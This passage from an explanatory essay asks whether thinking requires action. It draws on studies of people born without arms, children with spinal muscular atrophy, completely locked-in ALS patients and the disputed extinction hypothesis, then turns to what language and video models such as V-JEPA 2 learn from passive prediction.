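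In the first test, participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing the guitar. They saw each mime in 14 versions, lasting from a third of a second to more than two and a half seconds, and guessed the action after each one. The eight people needed a median of 4.3 versions to recognize an action, and 27 people with typical arms needed 4.7. So the eight recognized the actions from as little information as the people with typical arms.

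In the second test, the actor appeared only as 12 moving dots that marked his main joints. The table shows the median number of actions participants recognized, out of 20 of each kind.

| | Arm actions | Other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people with missing or shortened arms | 10 | 18 |
| People with typical arms | 14 | 17 |

The eighth person, who also had no legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in ordinary video, both groups recognized nearly all of them, so the dots caused the difficulty. Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think covert imitation is a backup for when an unfamiliar display is hard to match to memory, because an observer who can imitate the movement can keep it in mind for longer and work out what it was.

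The groups were less distinct than they sound. Only three of the eight people had no upper limbs at all, and one had normally functioning hands attached close to her shoulders. These people may also have developed unusually good vision to compensate, in which case people with arms might rely on imitation more than the results suggest. Even that would mean observers can learn to recognize actions without being able to perform them.

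*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that two participants with facial paralysis from birth recognized other people's expressions efficiently. They may have been exceptional, but two people are enough to show that a person can recognize an expression without being able to make it.

In *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task*, a man born without upper limbs judged whether drawings showed left or right hands. People are usually slower when it would be awkward to hold their own hand in the position shown, and psychologists had taken this as a sign that they imagine moving it. The man was as fast and accurate as the comparison group, and awkward positions slowed him down too. He must have known in some form which hand positions are awkward. He could have learned this from watching other people's hands, as a passive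 learner would have to.

Paralysis that begins later in life has a similar effect. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* reports that paraplegic people recognize the sounds of leg actions as well as other people do, but that people with spinal cord injuries are worse at recognizing a moving body shown only as dots. Many of them had walked for years before their injuries. If the loss of movement explains this difficulty, the advantage depends on still being able to perform an action, and having once performed it is not enough. But spinal injuries also remove sensation, so the loss of movement may not be the cause.

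### Children who have never sat up

People born without arms can still walk and explore with their feet and mouths. Children with type 1 spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, can do much less. They become weak in the first six months of life and, without treatment, never learn to sit unsupported.

Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, analysed the records of 22 untreated children aged 3 to 11. In the test, the children chose the missing piece of a pattern from six options. An examiner pointed to each option in turn, and the child signalled yes or no with a sound, an eyebrow or the eyes. The median IQ was 120, and no child scored below 100. The ten children with the most severe forms of the disease had a median movement score of 13 out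 of 64, compared with 32 for the other 12, but both groups had a median IQ of 120. Across all the children, IQ was unrelated to movement.

Zappa and colleagues had no comparison group, and they excluded from their initial 74 patients those who could not signal yes and no or had certain other medical problems. The examiner who pointed at the options also interpreted the child's signals, and could have cued the child unintentionally. These problems make 120 an unreliable estimate for children with the disease in general. They matter less for testing the claim that reasoning cannot develop without crawling and handling objects, because if that claim were true, no selection of patients should have produced these scores.

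Other studies are less favourable. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019) reviews nine studies of various types of the disease. Three found normal cognition, three found some abilities above average and three found impairment. The impairment was found mostly in studies that included more children with type 1. In one of these, 12 children with type 1 matched pairs of items by looking at them while an eye-tracking camera recorded their choices. They did as well as healthy children on the simplest task and worse on three harder ones, though unfamiliarity with the equipment may have contributed. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* describes two children with marked impairments.

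In the review, twelve two-year-olds with the milder type 2, who could sit but not crawl, watched an experimenter hide a toy under one of three cups and turn the table halfway round. They found the toy as often as healthy children did, but this may be because the test did not depend on crawling. In the infant study described earlier, crawling also made no difference when the table turned.

The strongest evidence that movement matters comes from *Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026), a study of 32 toddlers with type 1 who had received drug or gene treatment. Their median cognitive score was 85, against a norm of 100. Toddlers with better hand control had higher cognitive scores, with a correlation of 0.65, but overall motor function was not significantly related to cognition. One explanation is that children learn to think partly by handling things. But some of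 the cognitive tasks required the child to reach for or manipulate objects, and the disease may affect both hand control and thinking.

These toddlers could move far more than the untreated children, with a median score of 51.5 on the same 64-point movement scale, yet their cognitive scores were lower relative to the norm than the untreated children's. This makes it difficult to argue that how much a child can move determines how well the child thinks. It does not show that treatment or movement is bad for thinking, because the two studies used different tests at different ages.

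### Acting now and having acted before

Smith's experiment refutes the claim that thinking requires bodily movement at the time. Someone merely lying still might be making small movements of the eyes or throat, but curare prevented these in Smith. The experiment does not refute the idea that a thinker's brain has to be organized for action, because Smith's brain still was. Nave and colleagues could likewise argue that his experience is compatible with their view, because he could still have taken himself to be poised to act.

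This reply works better for Smith, who knew he would soon recover, than for someone who has been paralysed for years and has given up trying to move. It also makes the requirement about what the brain can predict, as with the idle heater, rather than what the person can do. None of the cases counts against the broader claim that a predictive mind needs action, if attention or regulating the body is enough to count as action.

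Brief paralysis also cannot show whether thought would eventually fade without any successful action. Locked-in patients go on thinking for years, but they can move their eyes. Only people totally paralysed for months or years could provide that evidence.

The adult cases do not bear on the claim that a mind must once have acted, because Smith, Bauby and Tavalaro had all led active lives. The children with spinal muscular atrophy come closer, but they are still not an adequate test. All of them could move their eyes, the first signs of the disease appeared at a mean age of more than four months, and 15 of the 22 in the study by Zappa and colleagues drove powered wheelchairs. The tests could not have included a child who had never made any voluntary movement, because that child could not have answered the questions.

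Evidence from people whose movement has been limited since birth counts against more specific versions of the claim. People can recognize what other people's hands are doing without ever having used hands themselves, and some children can reason well without ever having sat up, crawled or walked. If a history of action is necessary for a mind, moving the eyes and making a few weak gestures may be enough.

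## Complete locked-in syndrome and the claim that goal-directed thought dies out

People with complete locked-in syndrome cannot move even their eyes, and some have lived that way for years. Researchers who have worked with them for decades have proposed that the patients' goal-directed thinking gradually dies out. If that is right, a mind may need action to sustain goal-directed thinking, even if it can keep working for an hour under a paralysing drug.

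### How people become completely locked in

Most of the people in these studies have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. They gradually lose the ability to walk, speak and swallow, and then to breathe. Birbaumer (2024), in *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, estimates that 90 to 95% of patients and their families decide against life-sustaining measures such as a ventilator, so few people live long enough to become completely locked in. In those who do go on a ventilator, the paralysis keeps spreading. While they can still move their eyes, they can use them to spell out words, as people with classic locked-in syndrome do.

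Ramos Murguialday, Hill and colleagues (2011), in *Transition from the locked in to the completely locked-in state*, followed a 40-year-old man through this transition. He had been on a ventilator since 2000 and had communicated by twitching his mouth. When the twitch disappeared, they tested his face, his eyes and his anal sphincter, which some doctors had thought was the last muscle to fail. Only his eyes still responded, weakly and not every day. He last answered a question on 16 March 2008.

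Surgeons had already placed a grid of 112 electrodes over his brain, so the recordings could continue. Two days after he stopped communicating, his brain still responded differently to rare high tones among frequent low ones. The area that handles bodily sensation also responded when someone moved his hand. Vibration on his fingertip, toe or lip produced no response, and his sight was badly damaged because the surface of his eyes had dried out. The researchers tried many ways of communicating with him through the electrodes, but all failed.

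Doctors presume that someone in this state is conscious, but the patient cannot confirm it. Whether a patient counts as being in this state also depends on who is observing. At one stage, neither the researchers nor an eye-tracking camera could detect any eye movement in Birbaumer's best-known patient, a German man born in 1985 whom he calls F., but F.'s wife could sometimes still read his answers.

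### Intentions without effects

Birbaumer, a psychologist at the University of Tübingen, began trying to help such patients in the 1990s with brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into a signal or command. In 1999 he and his colleagues reported that two people with ALS who could still move slightly had learned to select letters by controlling slow changes in their brains' electrical activity.

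Kübler and Birbaumer (2008), in *Brain-computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, pooled the results of 29 people with ALS and six with other severe conditions who had trained with these interfaces. People who were more paralysed controlled the interface worse, but this correlation disappeared when Kübler and Birbaumer left out the seven patients who were completely locked in. None of those seven could communicate even a yes or no. Among the others, people who could barely move did about as well as people who could move a good deal.

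Birbaumer, Ramos Murguialday and Cohen (2008), in *Brain–computer interface in paralysis*, offered the possible explanation that voluntary, goal-directed thought might extinguish when it never has any consequences. They called this "a hypothesis worth testing". The term "extinction" comes from the study of learning, where a rat that has learned to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing if the food stops coming. Similarly, someone who is cold normally asks for a blanket and gets one, which keeps up the habit of forming such intentions. A completely paralysed person can form the same intention repeatedly with no result, so the habit might fade.

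A simple learning rule shows how this might work. Suppose the tendency to form an intention starts with a strength of 1, and each attempt moves it one-twentieth of the way towards the value of the reward that follows. If the reward is always 0, the strength falls to about half after 14 attempts and to 1% after 90. This rate is made up for illustration, as the hypothesis does not specify one. In *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, Silvoni, Occhigrossi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the first version of the hypothesis did not clearly define how long a person would have to be paralysed.

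Predictive processing theorists could reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Adams and colleagues treat an intention to move as a prediction that reflexes make true, and in ALS the reflexes no longer work. The experiment in which someone else moved the patient's hand suggests that some signals about the position of his limbs still reached his brain. These signals would contradict the prediction every time, and a system that learns from its errors should eventually stop making it.

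Suppose someone secretly disconnects the heater in the cold room. The system starts out 90% confident that the heater works, and believes that a working heater warms the room nine times out of ten. After one failure its confidence falls to 47%, after two to 8%, and after three to below 1%. It then has almost no reason to switch the heater on, either to warm the room or to find out whether the heater works. This does not affect its other abilities, though. It still reads the thermometer, and from a reading of 16 it concludes that the room is at 17 degrees.

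So the learning argument makes it plausible that people stop trying to do what they have found they cannot do. Birbaumer made the broader claim that goal-directed thinking would die out. He supported it with the ideomotor theory, which links thoughts to movements and their perceived effects. He traces the theory to Aristotle and to the American psychologist Margaret Washburn, who argued in 1916 that all thought originates in movements, some of them too small to see. On that theory, paralysis would remove the source of thought. But the adults under curare kept thinking without even the small movements, so a defender of the theory has to say that past movements can sustain thought for a while.

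### Paralysed rats

Birbaumer, Piccione and colleagues (2012) state the hypothesis most fully in *Ideomotor silence*. They describe their argument, part of which concerns rats, as "speculations", but they also claim to present evidence that learned voluntary responses and intentional thought extinguish during long-term complete paralysis.

Around 1970 the psychologist Neal Miller reported that rats paralysed with curare could learn to change functions such as their heart rate for a reward. The paralysis meant they could not have done this indirectly, for instance by tensing their muscles. Other researchers had trouble repeating the result, and in 1986 Miller himself co-wrote a paper reporting a failure to replicate it. Birbaumer and his co-authors noticed a resemblance between their patients and the rats in the failed replications. In both cases, a paralysed subject received feedback or reward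 for changing something inside the body and did not learn to do it.

The resemblance weakly supports extinction. These rats were paralysed only for the duration of an experiment, which left little time for goal-directed processes to die out, and their responses did have consequences, because they were rewarded. They may instead have been unable to control their heart rate at will. Miller's first results may also have been wrong for technical reasons, in which case the later failures show nothing about paralysis.

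In *Ideomotor silence*, Birbaumer and colleagues suggest that operant learning fails in long-term complete paralysis but classical conditioning survives. In operant learning, an animal learns from the consequences of what it does, like the rat with the lever. In classical conditioning, it learns that one event predicts another whatever it does, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a signal meant food. If classical conditioning does survive, researchers might still be able to communicate with patients by conditioning the brain to respond one way to true statements and another way to false ones, without the patient having to intend anything.

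This proposal made the hypothesis partly testable. Another prediction, from the 2008 review, is that someone who has mastered a brain-computer interface before losing control of their last muscle should still be able to use it afterwards, because their intentions would never have stopped having effects.

### The retracted report of yes and no answers

Chaudhary (2017), a *PLOS Biology* report that Birbaumer co-wrote, seemed to refute the hypothesis. It described four people with advanced ALS who answered questions through a device that shines infrared light through the skull and uses the reflected light to estimate blood oxygen levels. The reported accuracy was above 70%.

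In the general method Birbaumer describes, the patient hears 40 to 60 statements with known answers, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", and thinks "yes" or "no" for about 25 seconds after each. A computer program learns to tell the two kinds of response apart. In the next round, the program announces its classification after each statement so that the patient can adjust. Once it has consistently classified more than 65 to 70% of known answers correctly, the researchers ask questions whose answers they do not know, such as whether the patient's back hurts. They repeat these questions on different days.

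In 2019 the same journal published a reanalysis of the data, which gave significantly different results from the original, according to Scherer's *Thought-based interaction* (2019). Scherer warns that confirmation bias and the counterintuitive nature of probability can make researchers too optimistic about such evidence. Guessing by coin toss gets at least 14 of 20 yes/no answers right (70%) about 6% of the time. If researchers analyse pure noise in ten unrelated ways, the probability that at least one reaches 70% is about 45%. A score slightly above 70% therefore means little unless the researchers fixed the analysis in advance and tested it on answers they had not used to train the program.

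Later in 2019 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public research funder, found that Chaudhary and Birbaumer had committed scientific misconduct in this work. Birbaumer disputed the finding. *PLOS Biology* retracted the report, so it is no longer evidence that completely paralysed people can answer questions, but the retraction doesn't show that they can't.

Birbaumer continues to count the four patients against the hypothesis and does not mention the retraction. He also describes W. F., a woman from Hamburg whose family became unable to communicate with her in 2010. His team began working with her in 2012 and for several months got only chance results from her brain's electrical activity, but he reports that her blood-flow responses were then reliable for many years. If this is correct, she is a better counterexample than any later patient, because she had already been unable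 to communicate for two years when the work began. But the finding came from the same laboratory and used the same kind of measurement as the retracted report, so it needs independent confirmation.

### A man who learned to control a tone

The best evidence against the hypothesis comes from F., the man whose wife could still read his eyes. He used four methods of communication as his disease advanced, and Silvoni and colleagues collected what is known about each.

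| Period | How he answered | Recorded results |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | A camera tracked his eyes | None |
| 2017–2018 | Relatives watched his eyes through a transparent letter board | None |
| 2018–2019 | Electrodes detected very small eye movements while a computer read out letters | Copied text correctly in 7 of 14 sessions and spelled something meaningful in 5 of 9 |
| June 2019–June 2020 | Electrodes in his brain recorded neurons while a computer read out letters | Intelligible on 44 of 107 days |

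F. last communicated with his eyes in February 2019. In March surgeons implanted two arrays of 64 tiny electrodes, one in the part of his brain that controls hand movement and the other in the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements. He had agreed to the operation while he could still signal with his eyes.

For nearly three months, the researchers got no answers better than chance from the implant, whether they asked him to imagine moving his eyes, moving his hands, or being moved by someone else. Birbaumer recalls growing hopeless and wondering whether the hypothesis was true after all.

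On the 87th day the team let F. hear the firing rate of his own neurons as a tone between 120 and 480 hertz, updated four times a second, and asked him to raise or lower it. They suggested only that he try "thinking". According to Birbaumer, he succeeded on his first attempt. A high tone came to mean yes and a low one no.

Each day F. practised matching a target tone, then practised again with a short sound as a reward whenever he succeeded. He went on to spelling only if he got at least 80% of the rewarded trials right. Over the year he got 4,936 of 5,700 right, or 86.6%. To spell, he listened as the computer read out groups of letters, then the letters in the group he chose, and he had to confirm both choices. Each letter took at least four correct "yes" answers, and at 86.6% accuracy the probability of getting all four right first time is 56%. Chaudhary and colleagues, who published the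 case in *Nature Communications* in 2022, found that he spelled about one letter a minute. Silvoni and colleagues report that people with ALS average more than 23 a minute when copying text with an eye-tracking camera.

His first recorded sentence, on day 107, thanked Birbaumer and his team. Later he told his family how to position his head, asked to be given goulash soup and a beer through his feeding tube, suggested changes to the spelling program, and wrote "I love my cool son". These sentences are better evidence than a percentage of correct yes/no answers. A faulty analysis can make noise look like 70% accuracy, but it would not turn noise into a question asking a particular boy whether he would like to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*. Still, he is a single patient, and the team that studied him included the two researchers in the misconduct case, so other laboratories should repeat the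 result.

### Is one patient enough?

Silvoni and colleagues, who include Birbaumer, write that a single patient could disprove the hypothesis by becoming completely locked in and then learning, by operant conditioning, to communicate through a brain-computer interface he or she had not used before. F. appears to meet this description. He already knew how the computer read out letters, which may have made spelling easier, but controlling a tone with his neurons was new to him, and he learned it about four months after his last communication. The researchers cannot rule out that he did it by imagining the eye movements he used to make, but that would still be a surviving intention.

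They nevertheless conclude that the hypothesis needs reformulating. In their version, extinction may be caused not only by the length of complete immobility and the lack of rewards, but also by a "psychosocial" factor involving the support that patients receive from their family, carers and researchers. They leave this factor for others to examine. Support plausibly matters, since a patient with nobody to talk to has little reason to practise. But without a measure of support, the new version is harder to refute than the old one, because a defender can attribute any success to good support and any failure to poor support.

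A second defence of the hypothesis is that four months is too short for thinking to die out. Birbaumer writes that the extinction of thinking "does not take place", but also that one may assume a partial extinction over several years without communication. He bases the second claim on his other completely paralysed patients, who never progressed from answering yes or no to choosing letters, even after years of training. Only F., who had been completely locked in for a short time, learned to spell. But F. was also the only one of these patients with electrodes inside the brain, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the shorter silence and how much to the better device.

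F.'s first three months with the implant matter as much as his success. On day 84 he was completely paralysed and could not control anything, despite well-placed electrodes and attentive researchers. He would have looked like strong support for the hypothesis. Yet three weeks later he remembered which letters belonged to which group, and thanked by name a man he had met a few years earlier. His goal-directed thinking is very unlikely to have died out and returned within those weeks. He had probably been trying to answer throughout, and the method could not detect it. The same could be true of the seven patients in the 2008 analysis.

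### Other reasons for silence

Loss of the senses may instead explain why these patients fail to control brain-computer interfaces. Learning to control one requires feedback, and many early devices gave it on a screen. But patients who lose their eye movements also tend to lose their sight, because they cannot blink and the surface of the eye dries out. In the 2008 analysis, control of the device disappeared at the last stage of paralysis rather than declining steadily. Extinction would predict this, since people lose every way of getting a response only at that stage, but loss of sight would predict it too. F. succeeded with a device that used only sound. Ramos Murguialday and colleagues proposed that reduced sensation contributes to the extinction of thought, but reduced sensation could also stop people from learning to use a device without affecting their thinking.

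Sleep could also matter, because a completely paralysed person's eyes are usually closed and they cannot say that they were dozing when asked a question. Suppose a device classifies 80% of answers correctly when a patient is awake, and the patient is asleep for half the questions. Its overall accuracy would be 65%, which is too low to count as reliable communication. Researchers can look for signs of sleep in the brain's electrical activity, but drowsiness is harder to exclude. Silvoni and colleagues list drowsiness, fatigue and a short attention span among the possible reasons why F. produced nothing intelligible on most days.

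ALS can also damage the parts of the brain used for thinking, so the disease itself might stop a patient from forming intentions. The evidence on this is limited. *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes a late-stage patient who learned to match stimuli through a brain-computer interface. The patient grouped the stimuli into classes as healthy people do, but the study did not settle whether ALS makes people slower to learn new associations. Slower learning would make a new device harder to master without ending goal-directed thought. Ramos Murguialday and colleagues also cite recordings in which every completely locked-in patient in one sample responded normally to at least one complex cognitive task. Patients do not have to do anything during such recordings, so the recordings are better evidence of understanding than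 of intention.

The signals may change, or the program may be unable to decode them. Hill, Lal and colleagues (2006) quickly obtained usable signals from most of the non-paralysed people they tested, but could not classify paralysed patients' signals by the same methods. Programs that work on healthy volunteers may rely on patterns that a long-paralysed brain no longer produces. In the 2008 review, Birbaumer and colleagues mention two completely locked-in patients who could communicate no better with electrodes inside the skull. But those electrodes lay on the brain's outer covering and picked up the combined activity of very many cells, whereas F.'s penetrated the brain and recorded small groups of neurons.

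Vansteensel and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of a Brain–Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, describe a woman who used an implant at home for seven years. She relied on it more as she lost control of her eyes, but after six years she began to use it less, and she stopped when it became unreliable. They found no fault in the device, but her brain signals had weakened and scans showed that her brain had shrunk. They therefore thought the disease was the probable cause, though they considered other explanations plausible. F. also became less able to spell as his disease advanced. Extinction explains both cases poorly, because these patients had been using their intentions to get things done and were losing the ability anyway.

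A decisive study would compare people who had gone years without any way to communicate with people who had been paralysed for just as long but had always had a working interface. If both groups lost control at the same rate, the disease would be the likely cause. If only those without an interface lost control, and a device as sensitive as F.'s didn't help them, the hypothesis would have real support. There may never be enough patients for such a study.

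Failed attempts to communicate are weak evidence that someone has stopped thinking, whereas a single intelligible sentence is enough to show that they are thinking. To answer through an interface, a person has to hear the question, understand it, remember the instructions, form the intention and produce a detectable signal, which the program then has to recognize. Suppose that half of all long-silent patients still form intentions, and that an interface works for one in ten of those who do. If it fails for one patient, the probability that the patient still forms intentions falls only from 50% to 47%. At that success rate, all seven attempts in the 2008 analysis would have failed about half the time even if every patient had been thinking clearly.

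### What extinction would show about predictive minds

Suppose the hypothesis is true, and people who can't affect anything for several years stop forming goals. On the version in *Ideomotor silence*, they could still learn through classical conditioning that one event predicts another. They would be something like passive learners, except that they had once acted. This would be a serious loss, but it would not mean they had no mind. That conclusion needs a further argument that goals are essential to a mind, which the hypothesis does not provide.

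The gradual loss is also evidence that goal-directed thought depends causally on action. If acting on the world were part of what goal-directed thought is, the thought should stop as soon as the acting does. According to the hypothesis, it continues for months without having any effect on the world and then fades, as an unused muscle wastes. A defender of the constitutive claim could reply that the ability to act is what matters. But people with complete locked-in syndrome lose that ability too, and F. still had goals after four months without it.

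Extinction also would not show what happens to a mind without any action, because these patients may still act in broader senses. They can apparently still shift their attention. A patient who listens to one of two voices is rewarded by hearing what that person says, and one who tries to remember a song is rewarded by remembering it. If rewards sustain intentions, these intentions should survive, while intentions directed at other people and objects should fade. Anyone who claims that goal-directed thinking as a whole dies out would have to explain why effects inside the mind do not count as effects.

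The body also still partly regulates itself, for example through the heart and glands, although a ventilator breathes for the person and carers feed them. ALS can impair this regulation too, and Ramos Murguialday and colleagues cite studies that found reduced variation in heart rate. On Seth's view, in which predictive processing serves above all to keep the body in working order, a completely locked-in person still does much of what a predictive mind is for.

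Extinguished thinking might also be recoverable. Birbaumer compares it with the "learned non-use" that the psychologist Edward Taub found in monkeys. Taub cut the nerves that carried sensation from one arm, and the monkeys stopped using the arm even though they could still move it. When he tied up the good arm for several weeks, they began to use the affected one again, and stroke patients now receive a therapy based on this result. If goal-directed thought falls out of use in the same way, a patient who received a working interface after years without communicating could start to form goals again, which would mean that the ability had survived unused.

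Birbaumer's motor theory goes further than the extinction hypothesis. He imagines someone completely paralysed from birth whom others carry in and out of a house on a stretcher. He argues that, on this theory, this person would never form the concept of a house, because seeing it would not be enough. Complete locked-in syndrome in ALS can't test this, since F. had walked in and out of houses for about thirty years. The evidence from more limited cases is not encouraging for the theory. Infants respond to depth before they can crawl, and the man born without arms knew which hand positions are awkward. Both had some other way to act, but neither had learned these things by making the relevant movements.

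## What artificial systems learn from prediction alone

Nobody can study a person who has never acted, but some artificial systems come close to that condition. Large language models train by predicting the next token in an enormous quantity of text, and some video models train by filling in missing parts of clips. Whatever these systems learn during this training, they learn without acting.

Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Friston and Clark, argue in *Generating meaning* (2024) that learning from prediction alone misses what animals learn by acting. They accept that brains and generative AI both rely on generative models, but say an animal's model must capture and control how its own actions affect its senses, because its survival depends on those effects. Every action also tests the model against the world, which they regard as "essential to the development of genuine understanding".

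In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) call training passive when someone other than the learner selects and curates the data. Both kinds of model are trained this way.

### Learning, meaning and mattering

*Generating meaning* combines claims about learning, meaning and mattering, and evidence for one may not support the others. Suppose a passive learner that has studied last winter's temperature log now gets a reading of 16 and concludes that the room is at 17 degrees.

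The claim about learning concerns the structure of a system's model, such as whether the model treats temperature as the cause of a thermometer's reading or the reverse. If passive prediction produces only shallow models, experiments should be able to show this.

The claim about meaning concerns whether the figure 17 is about a room for the system itself or only for the people who read it. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, ask whether AI models generate meaning or whether it comes from users and the people who write books. They also ask whether an AI can know how to make a chair from a book about carpentry. In a similar example from the 2026 paper, people handle breakable things before they learn the word "fragile", so the word attaches to experience they already have. A language model starts with the word, and engineers may add images and movements later.

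The claim about mattering concerns whether 17 degrees is good or bad for the system. According to *Shared worlds, shared minds*, organisms learn what matters to them by sensing the state of their own bodies, so their models include what is good or bad for them. The 2024 article's highlights, reprinted in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning suggests future direction* (2024), combine the last two claims, stating that purposeful interaction gives organisms "a core understanding and a sense of mattering".

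Whether things matter to a system depends less directly on action than the highlights suggest. Sensing one's own blood sugar is perception rather than action, and the woman trapped under a beam had something to lose although she could do nothing about it. A passive learner trained on text lacks a body whose condition it could sense, and giving it limbs would not supply that.

Animals also do not learn everything by acting. *Grounded world models* reports that activity in grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves and so give it a coordinate system, can appear before the animal has any experience of navigating. The paper also includes recordings from an immobilised nematode worm, whose neurons still went through patterns that match forward movement, reversing and turning. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues conclude that much of the structure is there from the start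 and that action aligns it with the world. An artificial network usually starts with random connections, so it has to learn from data some of what evolution gave the worm. If it learns less than an animal, the cause may be its random starting connections as well as its passivity.

### Scaling up or going interactive

*Shared worlds, shared minds* describes three ways to build robots that understand their surroundings. Engineers can keep training them passively on larger and more varied data, let them learn by acting on the physical world, or have them learn in the company of people. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston favour more interaction, but they acknowledge that physical practice is slow and wears out parts, and that people have fewer opportunities to oversee systems that learn autonomously.

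They also concede that agency may be unnecessary. A large and diverse enough dataset might contain every contingency that matters, and a learner might form effective representations from it no matter how people collected the data. The 2026 paper similarly says it is unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners may converge on similar representations of some domains, such as space. The claim about learning therefore has to be tested by experiment.

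Their main reservation about passive training, that people's data confine the learner to what people know and express, is only partly right. Suppose one diary records the nights when the pipes froze, and a neighbour's diary records the nights when the hall door was left open. A reader of both could discover a connection that neither writer knew about. Video is less limited still, since a camera records much that nobody noticed. The limit is real where the answer depends on an experiment that nobody has done, as with the two lamps before anyone touched a switch.

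*Perception as self-organizing interaction* makes the stronger claim that predictive models without embodiment remain underconstrained and generalise only to a limited extent. Whether that is true depends on how the data were produced and on the task the model must perform with them.

### What a text predictor has to keep track of

A system that predicts text receives only words, but predicting them well can require it to keep track of the things the words describe. For example, a diary might list each press of a lamp's switch and end by stating whether the lamp is on. Each press switches the lamp between on and off. A system that uses only the frequencies of "on" and "off" will predict the last word correctly half the time. To predict the last word of a diary of any length, a system needs an internal state that changes with every press, which amounts to a simple model of the lamp.

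Good predictions alone do not prove that a network has an internal model of the lamp. If no diary in the training data has more than ten presses, a network could store eleven answers, one for each number of presses from none to ten. It would predict all those diaries correctly but have no answer for an eleventh press. Researchers can test for this with longer diaries. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads some quantity, here the state of the lamp, from the network's internal activity. A probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to intervene by changing its internal state and checking whether the prediction changes too.

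Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues accept that language models extract regularities about physical and social reality from text, some of them subtle, and that these support dialogue and reasoning. Engineers now build many robot controllers, called vision-language-action models, on top of language models. This suggests that text teaches more than which words go together. But these controllers also train on images and records of movement, and the paper lists continual learning, flexible generalisation to new tasks and robust interaction with people as unsolved problems.

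Text is also an unusual source for passive learning because so much of it records what people did and what happened next. Recipes, repair manuals and laboratory reports describe interventions, often with the reasons for them. In the earlier example, the watcher who read the resident's notes about the lamps reached the same odds as someone who had pressed the switch. A language model can likewise learn about causes from other people's actions if it can tell which sentences report an intervention and whether anything else influenced the choice to intervene.

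Another reason today's assistants are a poor test of prediction alone is that, after training them on pure prediction, developers usually train them further by reinforcement, rewarding some of the model's own answers over others. The model's outputs then affect what it learns from, so it is no longer a passive learner. An assistant's success at a causal puzzle might come from either stage of training. *Predictive Minds: LLMs as Atypical Active Inference Agents* concludes that language models still lack a tight loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects.

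### A million hours of video

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a cleaner case because its developers trained it on video first and added data about actions only later. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) collected more than a million hours of video, mostly from the internet. In each training step, they cut a clip into small blocks and hid some of them. One network, the encoder, turned the visible blocks into lists of numbers, and another, the predictor, predicted the numbers the encoder would have produced for the hidden blocks. The error was the average difference between the prediction and the target.

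Predicting these numbers instead of pixels lets the system ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. But it also allows a failure that predicting raw input does not, because an encoder that gave every block the same numbers would reduce the prediction error to zero. A passive learner cannot make its input predictable by going to sit in a dark room, but one that chooses its own description of the input can get a similar result by leaving out everything that varies. Assran and colleagues prevent this by taking the targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder that training does not adjust directly.

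The researchers then froze the encoder and trained small probes on its output. One probe identified the action in 77.3% of clips in a test of motion understanding. Another predicted what a person in a kitchen would do next. It scored 39.7% on a measure of whether the right action was among its five best guesses, a 44% relative improvement on the previous best model. Only the probes learned from labelled examples, so the encoder's information about motion came from filling in gaps.

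Increasing the training data from 2 million video clips to 22 million raised average accuracy on six tests by only one point. In a separate comparison, selecting clips that resembled certain high-quality collections raised it by 1.4 points. People therefore chose what the system saw, first by deciding where to point their cameras and then by selecting clips.

Prediction scores on clips similar to the training data do not show whether a model has learned how things move or only matches new clips to familiar ones. Suppose every training clip shows a ball rolling at between 1 and 3 metres a second. A model that multiplies speed by time and a model that copies the most similar clip will both predict well within that range. If a ball rolls at 6 metres a second, the first model will predict that it travels 12 metres in two seconds, and the second will predict 6. Only a test outside the range of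 the training data can distinguish them.

The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) also reports a study that used probing to compare several kinds of video model. The models carried information relevant to action, and the study found that this came from training them to predict rather than to reconstruct the frames they were given. This would be surprising if such information could come only from acting.

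### Sixty-two hours of robot arms

Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of the earlier video. At each moment, the predictor received the current image, the arm's position and the arm's next movement, and predicted the encoder's description of the next image. The training used no information about what the arm was supposed to be doing or whether it had succeeded.

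A person gives the trained system a picture of the desired situation. The system samples many sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, keeps those that end closest to the picture, and samples again around them. It carries out the first movement of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, using a single uncalibrated camera. In three reaching tests, it brought the hand to within 4 centimetres of the goal each time, and it could also pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. *From Generation to Simulation* reports a planning time of about 16 seconds per movement, versus about four minutes for a comparable system that generates full images of the future.

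This is good evidence against the strong claim about learning. The encoder learned about objects and space entirely from video, without any record of a robot's commands, and what it learned was enough to control a robot arm after brief training on the effects of the arm's movements.

In the short course, the predictor learned from recordings of people operating the arms by remote control. None of its outputs affected its data, so by both definitions it was still a passive learner when training ended. It first chose a movement during the test. Someone who believes that a system must control the sensory consequences of its actions to learn what they are has to explain how the predictor could reach for anything.

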